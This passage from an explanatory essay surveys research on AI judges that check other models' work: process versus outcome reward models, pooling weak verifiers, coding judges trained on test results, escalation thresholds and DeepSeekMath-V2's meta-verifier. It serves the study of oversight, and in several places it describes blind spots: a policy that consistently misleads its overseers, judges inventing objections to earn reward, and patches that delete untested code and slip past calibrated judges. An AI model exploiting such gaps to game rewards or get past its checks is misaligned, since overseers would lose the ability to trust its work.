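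The order was different in mathematics. The scalar process judge beat the scalar outcome judge, and both reasoning judges beat both scalar ones, with the reasoning outcome judge slightly ahead of the reasoning process judge. The smallest scalar outcome judge did worse than a majority vote. The distinction between outcome and process judges is less clear in this case because the outcome label for a PRM800K solution recorded whether every step was right, so the outcome judges also benefited from people's work on the steps.

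The researchers then gave the MMLU-Pro judges questions from other tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning outcome judge again did best. On medical and legal exams, both reasoning judges clearly beat the scalar ones. The medical and legal results come from only two policies, because the other three answered too badly to be useful.

Another experiment tested judges with narrow knowledge by training a separate one for each of the 14 subjects. The scalar judges did much worse than those trained on all the subjects, while the reasoning judges lost little and sometimes improved. A scalar judge may therefore need broader training data than a reasoning judge, which can make more use of what its underlying model already knows. This is a problem for attempts to make a judge safe by keeping both its output and its knowledge narrow.

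### Fifty steps at 99% accuracy

Part of Lee and colleagues' explanation for the process judges' weakness is that errors accumulate over a long solution. A judge that is right about each step 99% of the time, with independent errors, rarely gets through a 200-step derivation without a mistake, and even over 50 steps its chance is only

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

If rejecting one step means rejecting the whole solution, this judge rejects about 40% of correct 50-step solutions but only 5% of correct 5-step solutions. To accept 95% of the correct 50-step solutions, it would need to be right about each step 99.9% of the time.

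These mistakes mostly hurt good work. A judge that catches bad steps 90% of the time rejects a 50-step solution with one bad step about 94% of the time, because a false alarm on any of the other 49 steps also leads to rejection. When the judge chooses among several attempts, false alarms favor short ones, even though hard problems often need long ones.

Lee and colleagues also give a formal version. They treat a process judge's score as a product of step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, with some error $\delta_t$ at each step. The errors have an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$. Errors within $k$ steps of each other may partly cancel, but their covariance is never below $-\rho$, and errors further apart are uncorrelated. The expected squared error of the whole score is then

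$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\Big)^2\right] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

As long as $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, this bound doubles when the solution becomes twice as long. For outcome judges, the paper derives an upper bound that does not depend on length. But that result assumes that the variance of an outcome judge's error stays below a fixed limit at any length, and a long solution could well be harder to judge as a whole. The proof also multiplies the step scores, whereas the scalar process judge in the experiments used the minimum. The proof shows how errors can build up in a process judge, but it gives little reason to think that outcome judges avoid the problem.

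The experiments partly support the idea. Both process judges fell well behind the outcome judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the number of steps grew. The evidence on selection is weaker. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average length of solutions and a judge's advantage over majority voting was −0.61 for the reasoning process judge and −0.06 for the scalar one. With 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in either direction to stand out from chance.

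Process judges also have particular trouble with solutions that recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions whose steps were labeled by humans, about 15% of the solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. Larger process judges did worse on these than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more thoroughly to treat every step after a mistake as wrong. Outcome judges did better. To check whether they had simply memorized the answers, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome judges' performance dropped sharply, so they had been using the steps.

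Some solutions that contain a mistake but reach the right answer may have corrected the mistake, while others may have reached the answer by luck. A judge can accept both kinds for a multiple-choice question, but a proof with an uncorrected false step fails even if its conclusion is true.

### Noisy labels and missing long examples

The other part of the explanation is the training labels. Hiring experts to label every step in law or engineering is expensive, so a language model did it. It was instructed to mark a step as bad if the step was wrong or if confirming it would take significant effort. A process judge trained on such labels may learn to penalize steps that are correct but hard to check.

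Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping some of the human step labels in the mathematics data. The scalar process judge deteriorated quickly, but the reasoning process judge held up well, so noise alone does not explain that judge's poor results in other subjects. They suggest the cause was how they filtered its training data. They discarded a written check if its verdict on any step disagreed with the labels, which made checks of long solutions more likely to be discarded. The reasoning process judge therefore learned from shorter solutions than the ones it later had to assess. The filter kept 51% of the checks for the reasoning outcome judge but 28% for the reasoning process judge, and 13.5% for the latter in engineering.

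Two attempted fixes make this explanation less convincing. In one, a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabeled the steps, which replaced 60% of the labels. In the other, the researchers loosened the filter, which reduced the mismatch in length by about a third. Each change raised the share of checks kept to around 45%. But with either change, accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers with 16 attempts rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The format may be part of the problem, since even a well-trained judge of this kind has to stop at the first step it marks wrong and cannot check whether later steps correct the error.

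### How finely to divide the work

When decomposition produces hundreds of small checks that must all pass, each one has to be extremely reliable. Repeating the checks can help. If three checks of each step make independent errors and the majority decides, a 1% error rate per check falls to 0.03% for each step, and the chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake rises from 60% to 98.5%. Simply rerunning one scalar judge isn't enough, because the errors have to be independent.

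Another option is to check larger pieces. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, used scalar process judges to guide a policy as it wrote, dropping weak partial solutions, and varied the number of steps between checks. With a strong mathematical policy on a set of 500 competition problems, checking every third step gave a peak accuracy about 4 points higher than checking every step. Checking every third step also reached 88% with roughly a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%. A smaller general-purpose model did best on those problems with a check at every step. On harder contest problems, every pair of policy and judge tended to do better with fewer checks once it had a moderate amount of computation.

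One reason is that many checks were redundant. In more than half of cases, the judge's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. Blank lines are a poor guide to where one claim ends and the next begins, so a better unit to check would be a piece of work that can be right or wrong on its own. But larger pieces require more reasoning per check, and a scalar judge has to do it all in one pass. With enough computation, Chen and colleagues got better results by checking every second step with a larger judge than by checking every step with a small one.

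### Scalar judges at equal cost

Lee and colleagues gave every judge the same number of attempts to choose from. But their scalar judges took about 0.0005 seconds per solution, while the reasoning outcome judge took 0.057 seconds, over 100 times as long. A developer with a scalar judge could use the time saved to generate more attempts.

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar and reasoning judges, counting the compute used to generate the attempts as well as to judge them. The policy was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The scalar judge had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on correct and incorrect solutions to about 11,000 mathematics problems. It read only the policy's final write-up, because including the long preceding reasoning made it less accurate. The reasoning judge, Heimdall, was as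 large as the policy.

On its own, the scalar judge did worse than a majority vote on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students, and on a third mathematics test. It did only slightly better than voting on science questions. With 32 attempts at each problem of the 2025 AIME, the judge raised accuracy from 51.9% to 60.8%, while voting reached 66.6%. As with the coding judges trained on too few examples, a larger pool of attempts gave answers with inflated scores more chances to be chosen.

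The researchers therefore combined the judge with the vote. One method adds up the scores of all the solutions that give the same answer. Another takes the average score $\bar{r}_a$ of the $n_a$ solutions that give answer $a$ and subtracts a penalty if there are few of them:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left( \bar{r}_a - \alpha \, \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1} \right), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Suppose 12 of 32 solutions give the answer 70, with an average score of 0.60, and one gives 84, with a score of 0.95. Best-of-N selection picks 84. With the penalty, 70 scores $0.60 - 0.13 = 0.47$ and 84 scores $0.95 - 0.87 = 0.08$, so 70 wins. Selection with the penalty reached 69.1% on the 2025 contest, 2.5 points better than voting alone, and also beat voting on the other three tests.

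Scoring 32 solutions with the scalar judge added 2% to the computation needed to write them, while having Heimdall check each one once added more than 150%. Montgomery and colleagues combined Heimdall's verdicts with the vote in a similar way and found that two checks per solution made the best use of computation. With that setup, the scalar judge with voting was still more accurate below $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per problem, which is enough for roughly 34 attempts with the scalar judge but only 8 or 9 with Heimdall. Measured in time on a single H100 processor, the scalar judge with voting led by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. Heimdall overtook it at 22.5 minutes, because extra attempts had stopped adding many new correct answers. With only one check per solution, Heimdall never caught up, even with 128 attempts.

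The contest has only 30 problems, so a 15-point lead is four or five problems. The reasoning judge was also about 20 times larger than the scalar one, and a smaller reasoning judge might have gained more accuracy per dollar. Some evidence also suggests that extra attempts don't always help a scalar judge used without voting. When Lee and colleagues went from 8 to 16 attempts with their 70-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2% with the scalar outcome judge but rose from 75.4% to 76.0% with the reasoning outcome judge.

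A more serious limitation for oversight is that much of the combined method's accuracy comes from the policy, whose attempts supply the votes. If the policy makes the same mistake most of the time, or consistently misleads its overseers, the vote will favor the wrong answer. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for a patch or a research plan. The result therefore supports using small scalar judges as a low-compute addition to a policy that is already fairly reliable, but it doesn't show that they can oversee one.

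### Pooling weak judges

Votes can come from several judges instead of from the policy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 scalar and reasoning judges, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges vary widely in accuracy, so the more accurate ones should get more weight. Measuring each judge's accuracy normally takes a large set of labeled answers, but Weaver estimates it mainly from how often the judges agree.

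A simplified case with three judges shows how this is possible. Suppose half the solutions are right and judge $i$ gives the correct verdict with probability $a_i$, whether the solution is right or wrong. Suppose also that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1 - a_i)(1 - a_j), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 2c_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

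Three pairs of judges give three equations for three unknowns. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of solutions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, and nobody had to know a single correct answer. The equations have a second solution in which every judge is worse than chance, so one must assume that most of them are better.

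Weaver does the same with more judges and with separate rates for accepting right solutions and rejecting wrong ones. It uses a few labeled problems to estimate how often the policy is right and to turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts, and it drops judges that nearly always give the same verdict. It then computes the probability that each solution is right from all the verdicts $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ together:

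$$P(\text{right} \mid v_1, \ldots, v_m) \propto P(\text{right}) \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(v_i \mid \text{right})$$

The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, made 100 attempts at each problem in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answers were right 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing answers by majority vote raised this to 72.2%, and choosing them with Weaver raised it to 87.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 91.9%. An unweighted average of ten highly ranked scalar judges reached 69.1%, but Weaver used a different pool of judges, so the gap between the two overstates the value of the weights. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the same judges with and without weights, the weights added between 2.4 and 10.1 points.

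Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a scalar judge with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. On science questions it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that judging 100 attempts takes 35.35 exaFLOPs with the full pool and 1.01 with the small judge. That is a reduction of about 97%, although the paper's headline claim is 99.97%. The small judge is narrow in size, output and subject, and it learned to judge from much larger models. The researchers tested it on questions from the same benchmark as its training questions, so the result doesn't show that it can judge unfamiliar work.

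Shared errors can undermine the scheme. Suppose judges 2 and 3 in the three-judge example often make the same mistakes, so they agree on 82% of solutions instead of 62%. Their true accuracies are still 80% and 70%. The equations now give estimated accuracies of 99% for judge 2, 83% for judge 3, and only about 75% for judge 1, which is actually the best of the three. Judge 2's vote would then outweigh the other two combined. The pattern of agreement alone doesn't show whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.

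Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing gains from adding judges, which they attribute partly to biases the judges share on hard examples. The average correlation between judges' scores was only about 0.03 across all problems, but the average can be low even when scores are strongly correlated on the few problems where that does the most harm. Many of the judges are built on Llama or Qwen models. Judges can inherit dispositions from their base model, as Christian and colleagues found with "Freedom" and "Love", so 33 judges may provide far fewer than 33 independent judgments.

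### When a stronger judge stops helping

One stronger judge might be better than many weak judges that miss the same errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this is true. The study used 15 models, from 2-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o, both to answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text and to judge the answers. All the judges wrote out their reasoning. A problem counted as hard if few of the models could solve it.

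On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct solutions, but their ability to spot wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the policy's. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected solutions to the hardest problems, its own working contained a mistake in 39% of cases. A judge that checks solutions this way is therefore limited by what it can solve, which makes it poorly suited to overseeing work beyond its own ability.

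The strength of the model that wrote the answers mattered more for catching errors. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same family, so shared errors may explain some of the drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or failed to give an answer, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reasoned consistently from there.

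The drop makes a large practical difference. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the judge also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 92% of the solutions it approves are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, the figure falls to 82%, barely above the 80% with no judge.

On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems themselves were steadily better at judging solutions. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard problems about text, better solvers were no better at judging. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter judge. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when strong models wrote the solutions. In those cases, filtering out rejected solutions raised accuracy by at most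 about 10 points with either judge.

All these models are now old, and today's judges would score higher. Two models that reasoned longer before giving a verdict caught more errors on easy problems, but they too caught fewer as the policies grew stronger. This is discouraging for the plan to oversee strong policies with slightly better reasoning judges, because subtle errors on hard problems most need catching.

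It also suggests that a weaker policy is sometimes the better choice. On fairly easy mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch.

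## Judging code with a single-token verdict

Unlike exam questions, software usually has no answer key, but people can quickly check each attempt by running a test suite. Developers can train a judge on the test results and then use it where running tests is slow or impossible. Shum and colleagues did this on a large scale with SWE-RM, the coding judge whose score compares "yes" with "no". It reads up to 256,000 tokens before giving its single-token verdict.

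### From a working record to a score

The coding agent here works for up to 100 rounds, searching and editing files, running commands and reading the results. The judge reads the whole record and the final patch, then answers with one token, "yes" or "no", whether the agent resolved the user's request. The judge assigns a probability to each answer, and the graded score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two. If "yes" has 0.30 and "no" has 0.60, the score is $0.30/0.90 = 0.33$.

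The judge needs a long context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the records, and choosing among 32 attempts gave a working solution for 67.4% of the tasks. The full window let it score every record and raised the share of tasks solved to 74.4%.

Selection with this judge also helped a stronger policy. With 32 attempts per task, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller gain than the roughly 10 points for the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Flash. The judge did this without running any code. Two rival methods ran new model-written tests, of uncertain quality, on each of Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts and reached 65.0% and 67.6%.

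Shum and colleagues also used the judge in training, where they added its score $s$ to the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt can never receive a higher reward than a passing one, so the judge only ranks attempts that had the same outcome. The policy trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. It also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other sets of tasks. With the judge's score as the only reward, the policy improved faster at first on SWE-bench Verified but finished weaker.

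The combination helps partly because tests give no guidance when every attempt fails. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model being trained compare pairs of attempts with the same test result, showing it the correct fix for reference. They used these comparisons as a small extra reward. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 32.1% to 34.7%. Ranking only the failed attempts worked about as well as also ranking the passing ones.

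### Why good selection was not enough

A small invented case shows how two judges can be equally good at selection and yet one of them can make training collapse, as happened with Shum and colleagues' two early versions. A policy makes six attempts at a task, and two judges score them:

| | Right attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Judge B | 0.95, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 |

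Both judges select a correct attempt, but group-relative training strengthens every attempt that scores above the group's average, which is about 0.55 for both judges. Training with Judge A strengthens the three correct attempts. Training with Judge B strengthens one correct attempt and two wrong ones, and weakens the other two correct attempts.

The usual measure of this ability is the *AUC*, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt outscores a randomly chosen wrong one:

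$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Judge A orders all nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Judge B orders five of the nine correctly, so its AUC is 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. Shum and colleagues' two judges differed in AUC by 0.095, so the judge that failed ordered about ten more pairs in every hundred incorrectly.

*Expected calibration error* measures whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Shum and colleagues sorted the $n$ attempts into ten bins by score, with $n_m$ attempts in bin $m$, and compared each bin's average score $\bar{s}_m$ with the share $a_m$ of its attempts that were right:

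$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| a_m - \bar{s}_m \right|$$

Suppose 60 attempts score about 0.9 but only 60% of them are right, and another 40 score about 0.2 and 20% of them are right. Weighting each group's gap between score and success rate by its share of the attempts gives an error of $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.18$. The finished SWE-RM had errors between 0.047 and 0.080.

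A judge can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. If it gives 0.51 to every right attempt and 0.49 to every wrong one, its AUC is perfect, but its calibration error is 0.49. If it gives every attempt the policy's average success rate, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. Shum and colleagues argue that training needs both accurate ranking and good calibration. Misordered pairs push the policy in the wrong direction, and miscalibrated scores make the pushes too strong or too weak.

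The argument about calibration is the weaker of the two. Their derivation covers the simplest training method, in which the raw score multiplies each update. When training compares attempts with their group's average, a judge that scores everything 0.2 too high does no harm, because the excess cancels. The experiment can't settle whether calibration matters, since the judge that failed was worse on both measures. It was also trained on a different mix of policies and tasks, with a larger share of failed attempts.

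AUC can mislead too, because Shum and colleagues computed it over all 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so most of the pairs it compares come from different tasks. Suppose a policy solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A judge that only recognizes which tasks are easy would have an AUC of 0.90 but be useless for choosing between two attempts at the same task. Something like this may have happened with an older judge, SWE-Gym. Its AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts was 0.752, close to SWE-RM's 0.768, but using it to select attempts solved only 65.4% of tasks, fewer than taking the first attempt.

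### Newer results on harder tests

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The models OpenAI examined had also memorized some of the published fixes or task descriptions. A judge built on such a model might recognize a published fix instead of assessing the patch, although OpenAI did not examine judges.

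OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on attempts at SWE-bench Verified and at a second set of tasks in several programming languages. Four trained judges that never inspect the software project (SWE-RM was not among them) had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.67 on the first set and 0.52 to 0.63 on the second. The researchers' own judge, also called Dockerless, reached 0.81 and 0.72. It too ends with a one-token verdict, but it first writes two to four questions about the project, such as whether other code depends on the changed part, and runs copies of itself to search the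 files for answers. Only its final output is narrow. It also sees the correct fix, which overseers of superhuman work would not have.

The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter policy further, using different rewards. The table gives the percentage of tasks the policy solved. DeepSWE is one of the four judges that don't inspect the project.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
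|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Running tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSWE judge | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |

Dockerless gave most of the benefit of running tests on the first two sets. On SWE-bench Pro, running tests added only 0.4 points, so the similar scores there are weak evidence of the judge's quality. The DeepSWE judge added nothing on any set. This is worse than Shum and colleagues' results suggest, but SWE-RM was trained on about 170 projects and the DeepSWE judge on 10.

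Writing out reasoning doesn't obviously solve the problem. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a reasoning judge of the same size as SWE-RM on test results. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after it imitated explanations by GPT-5.5, and to 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of the test attempts were successful, so always answering "yes" would also have scored 66%. The final judge recognized 85% of the successful attempts and caught 64% of the failures. Hu and Chong did not train a scalar judge on the same data, so their results don't show whether the written reasoning helped.

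### What the tests cannot teach

SWE-RM's ability to judge code came from what its base model had already learned about code and from training on about 100,000 records that Shum and colleagues labeled by running tests. The tests for each task fail on the original software and should pass once someone fixes the problem. SWE-RM therefore learned to predict whether a patch will pass such tests, and passing them is only part of what makes a patch good.

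Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong and expect a large, varied dataset to average the errors out. That works for random errors. If 10% of labels flip at random, a patch with a 95% chance of being right gets a "yes" label 86% of the time, and one with a 30% chance gets it 34% of the time. The scores move toward 50%, but their order stays the same. Systematic errors, such as a "yes" for every patch that deletes untested code, don't average out, and more data only makes the judge more confident in the wrong verdict. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, software engineers judged that tests too thin to catch incomplete fixes were the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks.

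The labels leave out other qualities, such as maintainability. A clean, targeted fix gets the same "pass" as a brittle one that the next programmer will have to rewrite. A judge might pick up some sense of maintainability from its base model, but training on test results doesn't reward using it. General-purpose judges also have trouble assessing code quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on AI judges in commercial use, found that they gave too much credit for tidy names, clear structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs.

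Many software projects have no usable tests. A judge can still score patches for them, but there is no easy way to measure how often it is right. A judge may also lack training on hard tasks. Shum and colleagues removed every task that no attempt had solved, because the tests for such tasks are often unfair. This made the labels cleaner, but it also removed the tasks that were beyond the policies' ability, so the judge was never trained on failed attempts at them.

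### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

A narrow judge can decide the clear cases and escalate the rest to a stronger check, such as a reasoning judge, new tests or a person. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues proved in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) that if the judge is calibrated, the best rule based on its score needs only two thresholds. The system rejects work that scores below the lower threshold, accepts work that scores above the upper one and escalates everything in between.

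The thresholds follow from the costs. Let one stronger check cost 1, a wrong approval cost $a$ and a wrong rejection cost $b$. For a patch with score $p$, accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, rejecting costs $pb$ and escalating costs 1. Escalation is therefore cheapest between

$$t_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{1}{a}$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose a calibrated judge scores 1,000 patches:

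| Score | Patches | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 15 | 285 | Reject |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | 105 | Escalate |
| 0.60 | 150 | 90 | 60 | Escalate |
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 | Accept |

The judge escalates 30% of the patches. If the stronger check is always right, the system approves 20 of the 470 wrong patches (4.3%) and rejects 15 of the 530 right ones (2.8%). The total cost is $300 + 200 + 75 = 575$. Checking everything would cost 1,000, and using the judge alone with the best single threshold would cost 950. But if a wrong approval cost as much as 1,000 checks, the upper threshold would be 0.999 and the judge could approve none of these patches itself, so escalation would save less compared with checking everything.

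Real judges are not perfectly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a method that adjusts the thresholds as it learns from the stronger check. The method must also send that check a small random share of the confident cases, because otherwise nobody would know how often confident verdicts are wrong. With a 5% target for both kinds of error on mathematics problems, the actual rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. The method's formal guarantee holds for any stream of tasks, but it is loose. If the system rechecks 5% of confident cases, the main term in the guarantee's margin falls to two percentage points only after about 440,000 wrong outputs (at 95% confidence).

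Escalation reduced the number of strong checks, but by less on hard problems. On small Sudoku puzzles, a strong check of every move gave a solve rate of 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle. Escalation reached 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the narrow judge alone reached 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, escalation reached 60% with 2 checks per problem, while strong checking alone reached 63.5% with 2.8.

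A system can also escalate while an agent is still working. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score fell below a threshold, the agent proposed alternatives and the judge picked the best. The strongest version, which wrote a rubric before scoring, raised one agent from 75.47% to 77.20% on SWE-bench Verified. It called for alternatives on 3.43% of steps and added 9% to the cost, not counting the cost of running the small judge. A version that gave only a score reached 76.93%. These gains are modest, since results varied by about a point between runs.

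In those runs, the same small judge flagged doubtful cases and made the choice in them. Zou and colleagues also had the much larger model behind the agent make the choice, on the 202 tasks where outcomes varied most. The agent solved 68.48% of these tasks with no judge, 71.95% with the score-only judge in both roles, and 73.27% with the larger model choosing. The 1.32-point gain from escalating to the larger model is again smaller than the variation between runs.

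*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a first stage that takes less compute. A filter compares the internal states that the policy computed while it worked with states from past successes and failures, then discards half of 16 attempts. Tests and a final judge choose among the rest. For one agent, this cut the tokens used for checking by 62%, and the share of tasks solved rose slightly, from 59.26% to 60.06%. No later stage checks the discarded attempts, which is acceptable when other good attempts remain but would not work for approving a single patch.

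### Does the narrow judge doubt the right cases?

In the example with 1,000 patches, the 20 wrong patches that scored 0.95 never reach the stronger check. Calibration doesn't require errors to be spread evenly. Suppose 40 of the 400 accepted patches delete code that no test covers, and 18 of the 20 errors are among them. The judge is right about only 55% of those 40 patches and over 99% of the other 360. It is still perfectly calibrated overall, but it escalates none of the 40. Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, because it covers error rates averaged over all cases.

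Their mathematics results are partly reassuring. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the narrow judge's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.74, but its scores also moved toward the middle, so it escalated more. Its average score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for right solutions and from 0.33 to 0.26 for wrong ones. The judge therefore underrated right solutions more on harder problems without scoring wrong ones higher, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. Escalating these correct solutions wastes stronger checks but is fairly safe. However, the solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak policy. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss far more of a strong policy's errors, and a missed error does not trigger escalation.

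Zou and colleagues' results give another reason not to rely on the judge's uncertainty alone. In an early test, they ignored uncertainty and compared alternatives only when the agent was finishing its work, which was 4% of steps. The agent solved 76.6% of tasks, almost as many as it later did with the trained judge, although this was a single run. When they compared alternatives at every fifth step, it solved 75.0%. Checking more often could do harm. When the score-only judge chose at every step, the agent solved 67.16% of the 202 tasks, slightly fewer than with no judge.

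A judge trained on test results is unlikely to be uncertain about errors the tests miss. The patch that deletes an untested block resembles patches that earned a "yes", so it would probably score high and skip the stronger check. That check also needs different evidence, because running the same tests again would miss the same error. Random checks of confident cases help estimate how often approvals are wrong, but checking 5% of them would miss, on average, 19 of every 20 bad approvals. A fixed rule can cover known kinds of error, for example by escalating every patch that removes code nobody asked to remove, whatever its score. Wahi recommends letting such mechanical checks overrule the judge, so that it can never approve a patch that fails one.

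## Judging mathematical proofs

A judge of a proof in ordinary language has to decide whether the steps are valid. Developers can't run tests on the proof as they would on a patch, or compare it with a key as they would an exam answer. The question usually states the conclusion, so reaching it isn't evidence that the proof is correct.

Suppose we ask a model to prove that if $n^2$ is divisible by 12, then $n$ is divisible by 6. The model writes that 12 divides $n^2$, so 12 divides $n$, and therefore 6 divides $n$. The conclusion is true, but the proof is invalid because its first step is false. For example, 12 divides $6^2 = 36$ but not 6.

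In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning judge to find such errors and used its scores to train a prover, a policy that writes proofs. They began with a judge that only graded proofs and ended with one model that writes proofs, grades them and checks the grading.

### Rewarding a judge for matching expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems, mostly from mathematics olympiads and team selection tests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first versions tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then graded a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap scored 0.

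The judge reads a problem and a proof, without a correct solution for reference. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains both a list of faults and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The proof about 12 deserves a 0. A judge that gives it 0 earns a reward of 1, a judge that gives it 0.5 earns 0.5, and a judge that gives it 1 earns nothing.

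This formula ignores which faults the judge lists. A judge could falsely claim that the proof covers only positive values of $n$, score it 0, and earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues considered this a critical weakness, because nobody can trust a judge that invents its objections. Wang and colleagues found something similar. When they trained a judge on verdicts alone, its reasons got worse.

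### A second judge for the objections

The remedy was a second judge that grades the first one's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the second judge to match those scores. It is instructed to check whether each fault the analysis reports really exists and whether the score it gives the proof follows from those faults. It does not have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct. An analysis gets 0 if all its objections are wrong, and 0.5 if only some are wrong or if the objections are right but the score or wording is not.

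This grade, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became another factor in the first judge's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The judge that scores the proof 0 because of the invented complaint now earns $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$. If it identifies the false step instead, it earns 1, and if it lists both faults, it earns 0.5.

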